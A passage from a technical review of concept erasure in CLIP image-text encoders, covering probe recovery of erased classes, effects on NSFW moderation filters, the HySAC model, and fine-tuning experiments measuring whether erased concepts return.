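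In another test, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A probe then labelled 97.7% of the tenth class correctly, almost as many as with the original model. ImageNet contains many dogs and airplanes, so leaving such a class out of fine-tuning doesn't produce a control that was never trained on it. But a probe might do nearly as well on a CLIP model trained without dogs, because its features would also be very general.

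The meaning of a probe score therefore depends on the control it is compared with. In the study by Yong and colleagues, Selective Synaptic Dampening left a score of 70.2%, which is 25 points above their control but 7 points below the control from Gao and colleagues. The 85.2% score for dogs in CLIP has no control.

### Methods that aim at the features

Yong and colleagues also probed the two versions of POUR, the projection method of Le and colleagues. The fixed projection, POUR-P, scored 83.4%, and the encoder trained to imitate it, POUR-D, scored 70.2%. Both scores fall between the original model's 98.2% and the retrained model's 45.1%.

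A class can remain recoverable even when a projection works exactly as intended. In the earlier example of three classes at 120 degrees, removing the dog direction leaves a line on which dogs lie at 0, cats at −0.87 and horses at 0.87. A linear classifier that separates only "dog" from "not dog" fails here because dogs have the same average as the cats and horses together, which is the condition in the LEACE theorem. A three-way linear classifier can still identify dogs by scoring each photo at position $x$ with $-x$ for "cat", $x$ for "horse" and a constant 0.4 for "dog", so that "dog" wins only near the middle. Yong and colleagues' probe had ten classes, so this may account for part of POUR-P's 83.4%.

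Gao and colleagues instead stopped training the last layer, because changes to that layer alone can hide a class without altering the features. Before each pass through the data, they set each of the layer's weight vectors to the average feature of its class, centred and rescaled. They then froze the layer while the unlearning method trained the rest of the network, so the loss could fall only if the features changed.

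| Method on CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | Own output | Linear probe | Probe without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 80.7% | 85.7% | 92.5% |
| SalUn | 78.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 54.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| SCRUB | 33.8% | 60.7% | 74.8% |
| UNSIR | 12.9% | 31.2% | 85.3% |

The paper says that the versions with the remedy consistently score lower under a probe than the retrained model, but on CIFAR-10 random labels and SalUn do not. UNSIR's probe accuracy falls to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for a model that never had the class, while its accuracy on the other classes stays at 91.8%. Gao and colleagues count that as a success, but it is over-erasure if the aim is to match a model that never had the class. The remedy also weakens forgetting in the models' own answers. The original versions gave almost no correct answers for the forgotten class, whereas with the remedy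 even UNSIR labels 12.9% of that class's photos correctly.

Two networks can score alike under a probe and still represent the class differently. In the study by Yong and colleagues, SCRUB's probe score was 46.0%, less than a point from the retrained model's. They also measured centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same photos and equals 1 when the arrangements agree up to rotation and scale. On the forgotten class, independently retrained networks averaged 0.80 with one another. POUR-P and POUR-D reached 0.63 with the retrained networks, the original model 0.58 and SCRUB 0.52. By this measure, SCRUB had moved the features further from those of the retrained networks, although its probe score was the closest to theirs.

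### Information without the association

A probe learns the label "dog" from its training data, which in CIFAR-10 includes 5,000 labelled images of dogs, and builds a new link between their embeddings and that label. The retrained classifiers show that it can do this whether or not the encoder ever had such a link. The result for the erased CLIP means that its image embeddings still distinguish dogs from other things. A text search for "dog" could still fail to find them, because it depends on the text embedding, which the probe never uses.

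In SALMUBench, a successful erasure breaks the link between a face and a phone number. A probe could still tell one person's photos from another's, because their faces differ. A probe trained with phone numbers as labels would even output the right number for a new photo of one of those people, but it would have learned the number from those labels.

Anyone with labelled dog photos could use the information that survives in the erased encoder to sort the dogs in a photo collection from the rest, or to build a filter. A photo-to-photo search would probably find many of them too, but a linear probe is an imperfect guide to that because it can give great weight to a few informative directions, whereas cosine similarity counts all directions equally. The nearest-class-centre test is closer to such a search because it relies on plain distances, and on the retrained classifier it scored 30 points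 lower than the probe. Pujol Vidal and colleagues did not report that test for CLIP.

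## What erasure does to moderation systems

A linear probe can often still detect dogs in an erased encoder's embeddings, but only after someone trains it. A website that erases a concept may already have a moderation filter that depends on the encoder it is about to replace. The website needs its search engine to stop finding the concept but its filter to keep recognising it.

### Three filter designs

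The simplest design is a prompt filter, which flags uploads that score above a threshold against a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". LAION used CLIP to estimate whether pictures in LAION-400M were NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning mainly pornography), and labelled each one "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW". In a note reproduced in *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), LAION described the estimate as conservative, with fewer missed pictures but more false alarms. Birhane and colleagues counted the labels on their own search results and judged the labels unreliable for filtering.

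LAION later trained a small classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings, described in *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022). The classifier takes an image's CLIP-ViT-L/14 embedding and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW. CLIP-ViT-B/32 has its own version because its embeddings are shorter. NVIDIA offers the same detector for cleaning datasets and requires ViT-L/14 embeddings (*NSFW Classifier* documentation).

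The dataset project DataComp retrained this detector and used it to filter CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *DataComp* (2023) reports 97.4% accuracy for the retrained version and 96.1% for the original, and sets the threshold at 0.1. An audit, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), estimates that about 130 million pairs from websites in Cloudflare's NSFW category still passed the filter. Such websites also contain harmless pictures, so this figure isn't a miss rate, but it shows that the filter was imperfect even with the original encoder.

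Stable Diffusion's safety checker embeds each generated image and compares it with a fixed list of concept vectors. In Hugging Face's *safety checker* code, it has its own CLIP image encoder, 17 concept vectors and three "special care" vectors, none of them trainable. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the developer natolambert explains that the team hid the concepts to hinder reverse engineering and set a weight for each by hand. A stricter setting may also block harmless images, according to a code comment quoted by Boykis (2022).

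CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP-ViT-L/14 as the parent model, but its evaluation section is blank. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) found that the checker raised too many false alarms for their research on image editing, though they considered it suitable for warning users.

### Replacing the encoder

The effects of an erased encoder on these filters are inferences from how each filter calculates its scores, not measurements.

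CLIPErase pushes dog photos and dog captions apart, so dog photos fall below a prompt filter's threshold and the filter misses them. Lowering the threshold would help only if dog photos still scored higher than most other pictures. Safe-CLIP could instead cause false alarms. In the earlier example of perfect redirection, a dog photo and a cat photo both score 0.28 with the dog caption, so a threshold of 0.25 would flag both.

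If the erasure changes only the text encoder, the website can repair the prompt filter by going back to the prompt's old vector, since the photo embeddings haven't changed. A trained classifier needs no repair in this case because it doesn't use the text encoder.

After an edit to the image encoder, the classifier receives vectors that differ from those in its training data. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a projection that removes the direction $u$, a photo's score changes before rescaling by

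$$w \cdot Px - w \cdot x = -(w \cdot u)(x \cdot u).$$

Suppose $w \cdot u$ is 0.5. The filter's score then drops by 0.15 for a dog photo with a similarity of 0.30 to the erased text, and by 0.11 for a cat photo with a similarity of 0.22. The filter may now miss the dog because its score is below the threshold, but the gap between the two scores has shrunk by only 0.04. Lowering the threshold might therefore fix most of the problem without retraining. LAION's detector isn't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

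Safe-CLIP would impair an existing detector more. Poppi and colleagues designed it to work without adaptation in downstream models built for the original CLIP, and the detector is one of those models. If training moved an unsafe picture exactly to the old position of its safe partner, the detector would give the unsafe picture the safe picture's score. This failure would be easy to overlook because harmless uploads would still get normal scores, and the software would report no error because the vectors would have the same length as before.

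Replacing only Stable Diffusion's text encoder, as Safe-CLIP and SLUG do, does not affect the safety checker, because the checker has its own image encoder. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* includes the checker as a separate 1.22-gigabyte file. If a developer also replaced the checker's encoder, the new picture embeddings would no longer match the old concept vectors, and the hand-set thresholds would be wrong. SafeR-CLIP might damage the checker most, because its loss lowers the similarity between an unsafe picture and the old embedding of its unsafe caption, which is nearly the comparison the checker makes.

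A detector that runs on stored vectors can still find dogs in old photos until the website recomputes its index, but it may immediately start missing them in new uploads.

### What retraining can repair

Retraining can repair the classifier if the erased encoder still separates the concept from everything else. The 85.2% probe score for dogs suggests retraining would work after Pujol Vidal and colleagues' erasure. A prompt filter and a fixed list have no classifier to retrain, but a developer could replace their text vectors with directions learned from labelled pictures. Embedding the old prompts again with the erased text encoder would not help, since the erasure was meant to stop those prompts from matching pictures of the concept.

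The developer needs labelled examples of the concept, and an erased encoder makes them harder to collect. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes an earlier detector whose training pictures came from LAION-400M. They were chosen for their closeness, in CLIP's embedding space, to keywords for five categories, including "porn" and "neutral". This search would fail with an encoder that no longer connects the keyword to the pictures. The developer would then have to use the original encoder or label pictures by hand.

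Retraining a moderation classifier also becomes less effective as erasure becomes more thorough, though a small neural network may still detect the concept after LEACE has prevented a linear classifier from doing so.

A website can avoid these problems by keeping the original encoder for moderation and using the one with the concept erased for search. It then has to run both on every upload, and it still holds a model that recognises the concept. Keeping that model may be acceptable when the concept is pornography, but it would defeat the purpose of erasing a private person's phone number.

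### An illustrative count

Suppose a website that bans dog photos receives 10,000 uploads, of which 100 show dogs. The table shows how many of those 100 each filter might catch when the website replaces the encoder. Three of the numbers are rounded CIFAR-10 results from Pujol Vidal and colleagues: 66 for zero-shot labelling before erasure, 21 for zero-shot labelling after erasure, and 85 for the probe. The other numbers are invented.

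| Filter | Before erasure | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 66 | 21 | no classifier to retrain |
| Trained classifier | 90 (invented) | 40 (invented) | 85 |
| Fixed concept vector | 66 | 45 (invented) | no classifier to retrain |

The fixed vector and the prompt both start at 66 because the vector is the prompt's old embedding. The vector would stay at 66 if the filter kept its own copy of the original encoder, as the safety checker does.

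If each filter also flags 1% of the 9,900 other pictures, moderators have 99 false alarms to review. With the prompt filter, dogs make up 66 of 165 flagged pictures before erasure and 21 of 120 afterwards. The number of flagged pictures falls by only about a quarter, but the number of missed dogs rises from 34 to 79, so a website that monitors only the number of flagged pictures could overlook the failure. Real catch rates would differ, because a model tested on CIFAR-10 chooses among ten equally common classes, while a filter has to find a rare class among all kinds of pictures.

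### Measured effects on other systems

To test how an existing model handles embeddings from an erased encoder, Poppi and colleagues put Safe-CLIP's image encoder into LLaVA and asked the combined model to describe real unsafe pictures. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the descriptions were NSFW.

| Source of the pictures | NSFW descriptions, original encoder | NSFW descriptions, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
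| NudeNet | 62.6% | 26.7% |
| Web list of pornographic images | 46.8% | 19.4% |
| SMID | 22.2% | 11.7% |

A website that screened pictures by reading such descriptions would probably miss more NSFW pictures after the change. The test does not measure this directly, because a description can mention nudity in neutral words that GPT-3.5 might not count as NSFW.

The researchers also put Safe-CLIP's text encoder into Stable Diffusion. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on prompts that users had written for image generators, and from 26.2% to 3.6% on prompts from ViSU. Two detectors, NudeNet and Q16, classified the pictures. Q16 uses CLIP, so to check whether erasure had worked, the researchers relied on a CLIP model that could still recognise unsafe pictures.

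### Should a safe encoder forget or recognise?

Poppi and colleagues want an encoder that represents only the harmless part of a picture or sentence. They argue that cleaning web-scale training data doesn't currently work well enough, and that because many other systems use CLIP, one change to the encoder can make all of them safer. Yousaf and colleagues add that a developer can put safeguards on an image generator while it runs, but many other tasks use CLIP's features and inherit its unsafe associations unless someone removes those associations from the embeddings.

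In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) argue against removing unsafe content, though three of them had also worked on Safe-CLIP. They say removal limits a model's ability to tell safe content from unsafe and hides biases and flaws in the training data that developers should be able to find. Their model, HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), keeps unsafe content but puts it in a separate region of the embedding space.

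HySAC starts from CLIP-ViT-L/14 and trains LoRA updates to both encoders on ViSU. Its embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, in this order from the centre outwards:

safe text → safe picture → unsafe text → unsafe picture

Contrastive losses keep matching pictures and texts close together. Further losses enforce the order with cones like MERU's, placing each item inside the cone of the item before it. For an item with embedding $q$, the cone's half-width and the loss are

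$$\omega(q) = \arcsin\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert q \rVert}, \qquad L = \max(0,\ \phi - \omega(q)),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the curvature of the space, $\lVert q \rVert$ is the length of the embedding's spatial part, and $\phi$ is the angle between the cone's axis and the next item. With $\kappa = 1$, the half-width is 30 degrees at a length of 0.4 and 14.5 degrees at a length of 0.8. If a safe picture has a length of 0.4 and its unsafe caption lies at 40 degrees, the loss is the remaining 10 degrees (in radians), and training pulls the caption inwards.

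The order treats an unsafe scene as a more specific version of a safe one. This suits ViSU, whose unsafe captions are altered versions of safe ones, but it is less well suited to a picture that contains only unsafe content.

A picture's distance from the centre then indicates whether it is safe, so an operator can filter pictures by setting a threshold on that distance. The operator can also move a query along the line to the centre before searching. The search favours safe results if the query stops at the typical distance of safe content, and unsafe results if it stops farther out.

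### What HySAC's retrieval tests found

The table shows how often the first result was the right one in a gallery that contained both safe and unsafe items from ViSU.

| Query and intended result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption, its safe photo | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe picture, its safe caption | 4.6% | 19.1% | 42.1% |
| Unsafe caption, its unsafe picture | 68.4% | 47.7% | 81.1% |
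| Unsafe picture, its unsafe caption | 67.1% | 32.1% | 80.5% |

HySAC leads in every row, but it has an advantage over CLIP and Safe-CLIP because the operator moves only HySAC's query towards the kind of result scored as correct. A fairer comparison would be with the original CLIP plus a separate detector that removes safe or unsafe items from the results. SafeR-CLIP, which doesn't adjust the query either, was later tested against HySAC in the SafeR-CLIP experiment and came close to its result on the first task, but not on the second.

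Both the geometry and the safety cones seem necessary. The 30.5% fell to 1.4% without the loss that places unsafe text inside the safe picture's cone, and to 2.1% with similar losses in ordinary flat space.

When real unsafe pictures were mixed into 10,000 from LAION-400M, HySAC returned a safe first result 80.1% to 97.9% of the time, more often than Safe-CLIP in five of six comparisons. But picking at random from a gallery like the one in Safe-CLIP's tests gives a safe result 91% of the time. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues acknowledge that moving a query towards the safe region may make results less relevant, and they had no real data with matching safe alternatives to measure this.

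### HySAC as a detector

They also compared HySAC with existing detectors, which ran on their usual encoders rather than erased ones. One test used 1,000 nude pictures from NudeNet. The other, Mixed NSFW, had 205 pictures of nudity, violence or firearms and 237 safe pictures without people. The "CLIP distance" filter uses the same method as Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

| Detector | NudeNet, unsafe caught | Mixed NSFW, unsafe caught | Mixed NSFW, safe flagged |
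|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 97.3% | 89.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP distance | 86.4% | 77.9% | 2.0% |
| HySAC | 99.5% | 93.2% | 16.5% |

HySAC catches the most unsafe pictures but raises far more false alarms. If the rates in the last two columns held for 10,000 uploads with 100 unsafe pictures, HySAC would catch 93 and wrongly flag about 1,630 harmless ones. LAION's classifier would catch 89 and wrongly flag about 10. Safe pictures without people are an easy test for a nudity filter, which in practice has to handle pictures taken at beaches and swimming pools.

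The two HySAC results use different thresholds, 0.52 for NudeNet and 0.53 for Mixed NSFW. At 0.53, HySAC catches only 89.2% of the NudeNet pictures. At 0.52, it flags 43.7% of the safe pictures in Mixed NSFW. A website would have to choose one threshold, so it could not get both results.

The paper reports the highest accuracy on Mixed NSFW for HySAC, at 78.9%, compared with 76.9% for LAION's classifier. These accuracies don't match the error rates, which imply about 88% for HySAC and 95% for LAION's classifier. The error rates may contain mistakes too, since 0.1% of 237 pictures is less than one picture. The results support the claim that HySAC can recognise unsafe content, but not the claim that it is a better filter than LAION's classifier.

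### Compatibility and misuse

Yousaf and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, reply that hyperbolic methods are "currently incompatible with downstream applications". Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues concede part of this. To use HySAC with Stable Diffusion, a developer would have to adapt the image-generating network to the new embeddings, whereas Safe-CLIP's text encoder works without changes. LAION's classifier would presumably need retraining too, although a website could use HySAC's own distance threshold instead.

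HySAC also makes unsafe material easier to find. In a gallery of only unsafe pictures, HySAC ranked the right one first for 81.4% of unsafe captions, compared with 73.1% for CLIP and 58.0% for Safe-CLIP. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues respond that people can misuse any vision-language model, and they planned to release HySAC without the code for moving queries towards unsafe content. The information remains in the weights, however, so anyone who has the model and understands the method could write the missing code.

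Whether erasure is the better choice depends on the concept and on who will have the encoder. A moderation team has to recognise violence and pornography, and erasing those concepts from its encoder would make its work harder. It has no comparable need for an encoder that links a private person's face to a phone number, so the need to recognise harmful content gives little reason to keep that association.

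## Fine-tuning experiments on erased CLIP models

Any CLIP model will recognise dogs after fine-tuning on enough labelled dog photos. An erased model's improvement therefore counts as the concept returning only if it is larger than the improvement of a clean reference model fine-tuned on the same photos.

Let $a_E(k)$ be the erased model's accuracy on the concept after training on $k$ examples per class, and $a_C(k)$ the clean model's. The return is

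$$\text{return}(k) = \big(a_E(k) - a_E(0)\big) - \big(a_C(k) - a_C(0)\big).$$

If 16 photos per breed raise an erased model's accuracy from 2% to 60% and a clean model's from 5% to 55%, then 8 points of the erased model's 58-point gain are the return of the erased concept, and the other 50 are new learning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly uses a retrained language model as a baseline for what an erased model recovers when fine-tuned on harmless data. Ideally, fine-tuning the retrained model on the same data does not bring back the deleted content.

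A formal definition explains why a test straight after erasure can't settle the matter. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, require the erased and retrained models to be almost interchangeable. For every set $R$ of possible outcomes,

$$P[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\text{erased} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Their outcomes include the weights as well as the outputs. If the inequalities hold for the weights, they also hold after any further training, because the same training procedure turns similar distributions of weights into similar distributions of results. If they hold only for the outputs, two models can give the same answers now and still learn dogs at different speeds. Zero-shot accuracy checks only outputs.

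### Seven datasets and 14 methods

Kravets and colleagues ran 5,880 fine-tuning experiments on CLIP models erased with Selective Synaptic Dampening. They wanted to compare "few-shot" methods, which adapt CLIP with a handful of labelled photos per class.

The seven datasets cover dog breeds, bird species, flowers, cars, aircraft, human actions and everyday objects. The researchers erased one dataset at a time from CLIP, then taught the model the same classes again with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 photos per class. They tested 13 existing methods and their own, SEPRES, using three random seeds and four strengths of erasure. At the mildest strength, the weighted average accuracy on five other datasets fell by less than three points.

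The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets at that strength.

| Model and method | No examples | 1 per class | 4 per class | 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased CLIP, CoOp | 3.5% | 8.1% | 15.7% | 22.0% |
| Erased CLIP, CLIP-LoRA | 3.5% | 7.9% | 19.0% | 30.4% |
| Erased CLIP, SEPRES | 3.5% | 32.7% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| Original CLIP, CoOp | 62.3% | 64.0% | 71.7% | 78.5% |
| Original CLIP, CLIP-LoRA | 62.3% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 82.5% |
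| Original CLIP, SEPRES | 62.3% | 68.5% | 75.3% | 82.3% |

The paper lists the erased model's starting accuracy as 0.035 in a table of percentages, but this must be a fraction, equal to 3.5%. For dog breeds, the table lists 0.020 without examples and 2.000 for the CLIP-Adapter method with one example, which fits a starting accuracy of 2.0%.

CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. CLIP-LoRA trains low-rank updates to the encoders. With 16 examples, both methods remain more than 50 points below their results on the original CLIP, while SEPRES comes within 5.4 points. On flowers, SEPRES reaches 97.6% with the erased model and 97.5% with the original. On dog breeds, it reaches 67.9%, compared with 59.1% for the original CLIP without any examples.

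Someone who tried only CoOp would have concluded that the erasure was durable. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where fine-tuning attacks recovered little even though the forgotten classes could remain clustered in the features. An attack built to exploit those clusters recovered the classes with only a few forgotten samples. A failed recovery can therefore reflect the limits of the method used rather than durable erasure.

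### Why SEPRES recovers so much more

SEPRES combines two earlier methods. SEP inserts learned vectors into the layers of both encoders and mixes them with the encoders' own internal vectors. TaskRes adds a learned vector to the finished text embedding of each class. If $W_{\text{SEP}}$ contains SEP's text embeddings, one row per class, then SEPRES classifies photos with

$$W = W_{\text{SEP}} + \alpha Y,$$

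where $Y$ starts at zero and training can change each of its rows separately. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.1.

Kravets and colleagues attribute the advantage to the location of the new parameters. Vectors inserted into CLIP's layers have to pass through the rest of the network, which forces them to conform to what CLIP already represents. A vector added at the end does not have this constraint.

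The results for individual datasets suggest something more specific. This table shows accuracy with 16 examples per class on the erased models.

| | Dogs | Birds | Flowers | Objects | Actions | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 17.3 | 19.2 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 | 20.2 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 19.5 | 23.1 | 50.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 39.1 | 46.1 |
| SEP | 20.2 | 24.9 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 35.1 | 46.0 |
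| TaskRes | 11.8 | 21.1 | 15.9 | 59.8 | 28.4 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| SEPRES | 67.9 | 79.4 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 80.8 | 69.6 | 48.0 |

CoOp, CLIP-LoRA and SEP train different parts of the model, yet all three reach only about 18% on objects and 50% on flowers. More photos hardly help. CLIP-LoRA scores 17.9% on objects with eight examples and 18.0% with 16. Because the methods differ so much, their shared limit probably comes from something outside all of them.

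The erasure may have left the text encoder unable to distinguish some class names. The encoder first looks up a stored vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a token occurs only in the names of erased classes, its vector has no Fisher information on the retain set, so the dampening rule multiplies it by zero. If "beagle" and "pug" are each a single token of this kind, "a photo of a beagle" and "a photo of a pug" become the same input to the encoder's later layers. The two sentences then get the same embedding, and every photo scores equally with both, no matter how those layers are retrained.

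A separate vector for each class breaks the tie. If a beagle photo scores 0.25 with both names and the learned vector for "beagle" adds 0.05, the photo gets the right label. This would explain why TaskRes, the weakest method in four of the seven columns, is far above the common ceiling on objects. It would also explain why CLIP-LoRA nearly matches SEPRES on aircraft. Names such as "737-300" consist mostly of digits, which also occur in the names of cars in the retain set, so their vectors would have survived.

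Kravets and colleagues don't test this explanation, but anyone with the erased models could test it by comparing the text embeddings of the erased names. If it is right, CoOp and CLIP-LoRA do poorly largely because those text embeddings are damaged, and their results give little information about the photo embeddings.

The extra vectors aren't enough on their own. Averaged over all numbers of examples, SEPRES scores 56.4%, while its two components score 21.5% and 11.5% alone. (The paper's labels for the components seem to be swapped, since 21.5% is SEP's average in its main results.) One plausible reason is that SEP's changes to the image encoder separate the photos again, and the TaskRes vectors then give each group its own label.

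SEPRES also depends heavily on how much general knowledge CLIP retains. With 16 examples per class, it still reached 65.4% after aggressive erasure removed about half of that knowledge, but only 18.8% after erasure removed about 90%. Sixteen photos per class are therefore too few to teach these classes to a network that has lost most of its general knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether SEPRES built on general features, such as fur and wheels, or on remaining traces of the erased classes.

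SEPRES only partly restores an erased concept for a search engine, because it learns one vector for each class in a fixed list. A company could query a re-indexed collection with the "beagle" vector and probably find beagles. But a search for "sleepy beagle puppy" would still depend on the text encoder, which SEPRES does not train on such phrases.

### CLIP models that never saw the classes

The 76.9% can't be compared with a result from the same CLIP trained without dogs, because nobody outside OpenAI can retrain it. So Kravets and colleagues built a smaller control. They trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, with captions made from the class names, and left out the dog, bird or vehicle classes. They also trained a model on all of ImageNet and erased the same groups from it, then applied all 14 methods to both kinds of model.

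The table shows accuracy on the missing classes, averaged over dogs, birds and vehicles.

| Method | Examples per class | Erased model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| CoOp | 16 | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| CLIP-LoRA | 16 | 15.4% | 13.6% |
| SEP | 16 | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| TaskRes | 16 | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| SEPRES | 1 | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| SEPRES | 4 | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| SEPRES | 16 | 41.8% | 24.0% |

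The paper concludes that erasing classes has a similar effect to never learning them, which is a fair description of the scores for most methods. It also cites two-dimensional plots of the image features, where the missing classes overlap with others in both the erased models and the models that never learned them, but form clear clusters in the full model.

But SEPRES improved accuracy much more on the erased models, by 37.1 points with 16 examples per class, compared with 17.0 on the clean models. The return is therefore about 20 points by the formula above, with 32 points for birds, 16 for dogs and 13 for vehicles. With four examples per class, the erased models did about as well as the clean models did with 16.

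The other methods are weak evidence against this result because most of them barely learned anything. CoOp made the clean models less accurate than they were without examples. If a method fails on both clean and erased models, their scores will be similar regardless of what the erasure left behind. TaskRes, which like SEPRES uses separate vectors, also scored nearly twice as high on the erased models.

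This is direct evidence of relearning in CLIP, and it comes from a paper that draws the opposite conclusion. It has several weaknesses, however:

- The erased models were better in general. They labelled 55% to 56% of photos from the other classes correctly, while the clean models managed 48% to 53%. Better general features could speed up the learning of any new class. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the return was largest for birds and the advantage on other classes was largest for dogs.
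- The three random seeds apply to the few-shot training. The paper apparently has only one clean model for each group of classes, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gap.
- Only one erasure method took part, and relearning may be harder after CLIPErase or Safe-CLIP.

The 20 points also can't be subtracted from the 76.9% on OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from far more data than ImageNet contains. A clean model trained on that much data would have richer features and would probably learn dog breeds much faster than the small one did, so more of the 76.9% might be fresh learning. In this study's clean models, fresh learning already varied with the other classes available. Dogs, which differed most from the rest of ImageNet by the paper's measure, reached only 13.5% with 16 examples, while birds and vehicles reached about 30%.

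### Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data

In these experiments, researchers deliberately taught the model the erased classes. A developer is more likely to fine-tune an erased encoder on something else, such as product photos or diagrams. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) call a person who weakens a safety measure this way an "unintentional attacker", and they built a benchmark for image generators around this case. Unrelated data also makes the results easier to interpret. A model can't learn much about dogs from diagrams, so if it recognises dogs better afterwards, most of the improvement probably comes from the erased concept returning.

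A brief search of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no such test of CLIP encoders erased with Safe-CLIP, CLIPErase or SLUG. The search did not include a separate query for projection methods, and papers on other subjects may include a test of any of these methods.

Recent papers on CLIP erasure mostly test the encoder right after erasure, without further training. Lin and colleagues evaluate ICED by zero-shot accuracy on the erased classes, the retained classes and the full dataset. In one experiment with SLUG, Cai and colleagues reduced zero-shot accuracy on seven ImageNet classes, including rifles and school buses, to 0.0%, while accuracy on the remaining classes fell by at most about two points. Accuracy in the experiments of Kravets and colleagues also started near zero, so a score of 0.0% is little evidence of how much accuracy fine-tuning on 16 photos would restore.

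*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Safe-CLIP, labels generated captions and pictures separately as safe or unsafe, so that training redirects only the unsafe ones. The listed evaluations cover retrieval, two image generators, LLaVA and human judgments of safety, but not further training of the encoder.

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) included SLUG in a retraining study on a different kind of model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a chat model that accepts images. They erased three celebrities from the model, then fine-tuned it on photos from the same distribution as the forget set, or on different but related data. The original model, which still knew the celebrities, wrote the training answers. Those answers could teach the names to any model, including one that never knew them, so the experiment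 doesn't show whether the erased knowledge returned or the model learned the names anew.

In March 2026, Selvas-Sala and colleagues listed a relearning test for SALMUBench as future work, because the benchmark's current scores can't show whether a method removed the information or only suppressed it.

### What an adequate test would need

SALMUBench already supplies the most expensive ingredients, the compromised model and the clean one. A relearning test should start from four models:

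| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Compromised | Shows how well the facts can be retrieved without any erasure |
| Compromised, then erased | The model under test |
| Clean | Shows what fresh learning alone achieves |
| Clean, then erased in the same way | Shows whether damage from the erasure itself changes the speed of learning |

The last model matters because erasure can distort an encoder that contains nothing to erase, as the benchmark's checks showed. A damaged encoder might learn slowly, which would hide the return of an erased concept. Its similarity scores might also rise because training repairs the damage. For example, matched private pairs score far lower after CLIPErase than in the clean model, and ordinary training could raise those scores without restoring any phone numbers.

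The test should therefore measure whether the model can pick out the right fact among many wrong ones. SALMUBench does this with a retrieval score and a classifier that separates true pairs from shuffled ones.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares how language models relearn from the forget set, the retain set and unrelated data, and a CLIP experiment could usefully choose its training data the same way. For a sharper test using private facts, the experimenter could fine-tune on the facts about half of the erased people and test only the other half. Nobody can work out one person's phone number from another's, so a clean model could not learn the tested numbers. If the erased model retrieved them more often than the clean one, it must have kept them.

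This shortcut doesn't work for dogs, because a model that learns 60 breeds will recognise others more easily. A test on dogs needs a clean model for every comparison, with other photos replacing the missing dogs so that both models train on the same amount of data. It should include one set of cats and wolves and another with no animals. The earlier gradient calculation suggests that even cat and pizza photos can move dog photos back towards an erased direction.

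The study of SEPRES shows why one fine-tuning method isn't enough. The experimenter should try at least a linear probe, low-rank updates, training all weights and a method with separate class vectors, and choose a learning rate for each model. For projections, the optimiser matters too, since Adam can restore a direction that plain gradient descent leaves erased.

Measurements should begin early and continue throughout training. In SALMUBench, training on retained pairs alone was enough to suppress the private facts, so testing only at the end might miss facts that had temporarily returned.

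At each checkpoint, the experimenter should recompute the index and run text-to-photo and photo-to-photo searches, using wordings that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. The experimenter could then compare methods by how much of the concept returns after a fixed number of examples, and by how many examples the erased model needs to match the clean one. Several clean models with different seeds would show how large a gap chance alone can produce.

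*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), a study of networks trained on logical clauses, measures how far later fine-tuning moves the weights back along the path the erasure took. The same calculation would work for CLIP if the experimenter kept copies of the weights from before and after the erasure. A large movement back along that path, together with better retrieval, would suggest that fine-tuning was undoing the erasure, whereas fresh learning could move the weights in a different direction.

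Most of this work would take little compute for private facts, because both SALMUBench models are public and the benchmark's forget set is small. For dogs, someone would first have to train a clean CLIP model, which would take about 8,300 processor-hours at the speed Selvas-Sala and colleagues report.

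## Fine-tuning experiments on related models

Only one of the CLIP studies compared relearning in an erased model with relearning in a clean one. Researchers have run more such tests on image classifiers, image generators, language models, knowledge graphs and chat models that accept images. Each of these shares something with CLIP, such as an image encoder or an erasure method, but none of these tests used paired image and text encoders.

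### Three celebrities in a chat model

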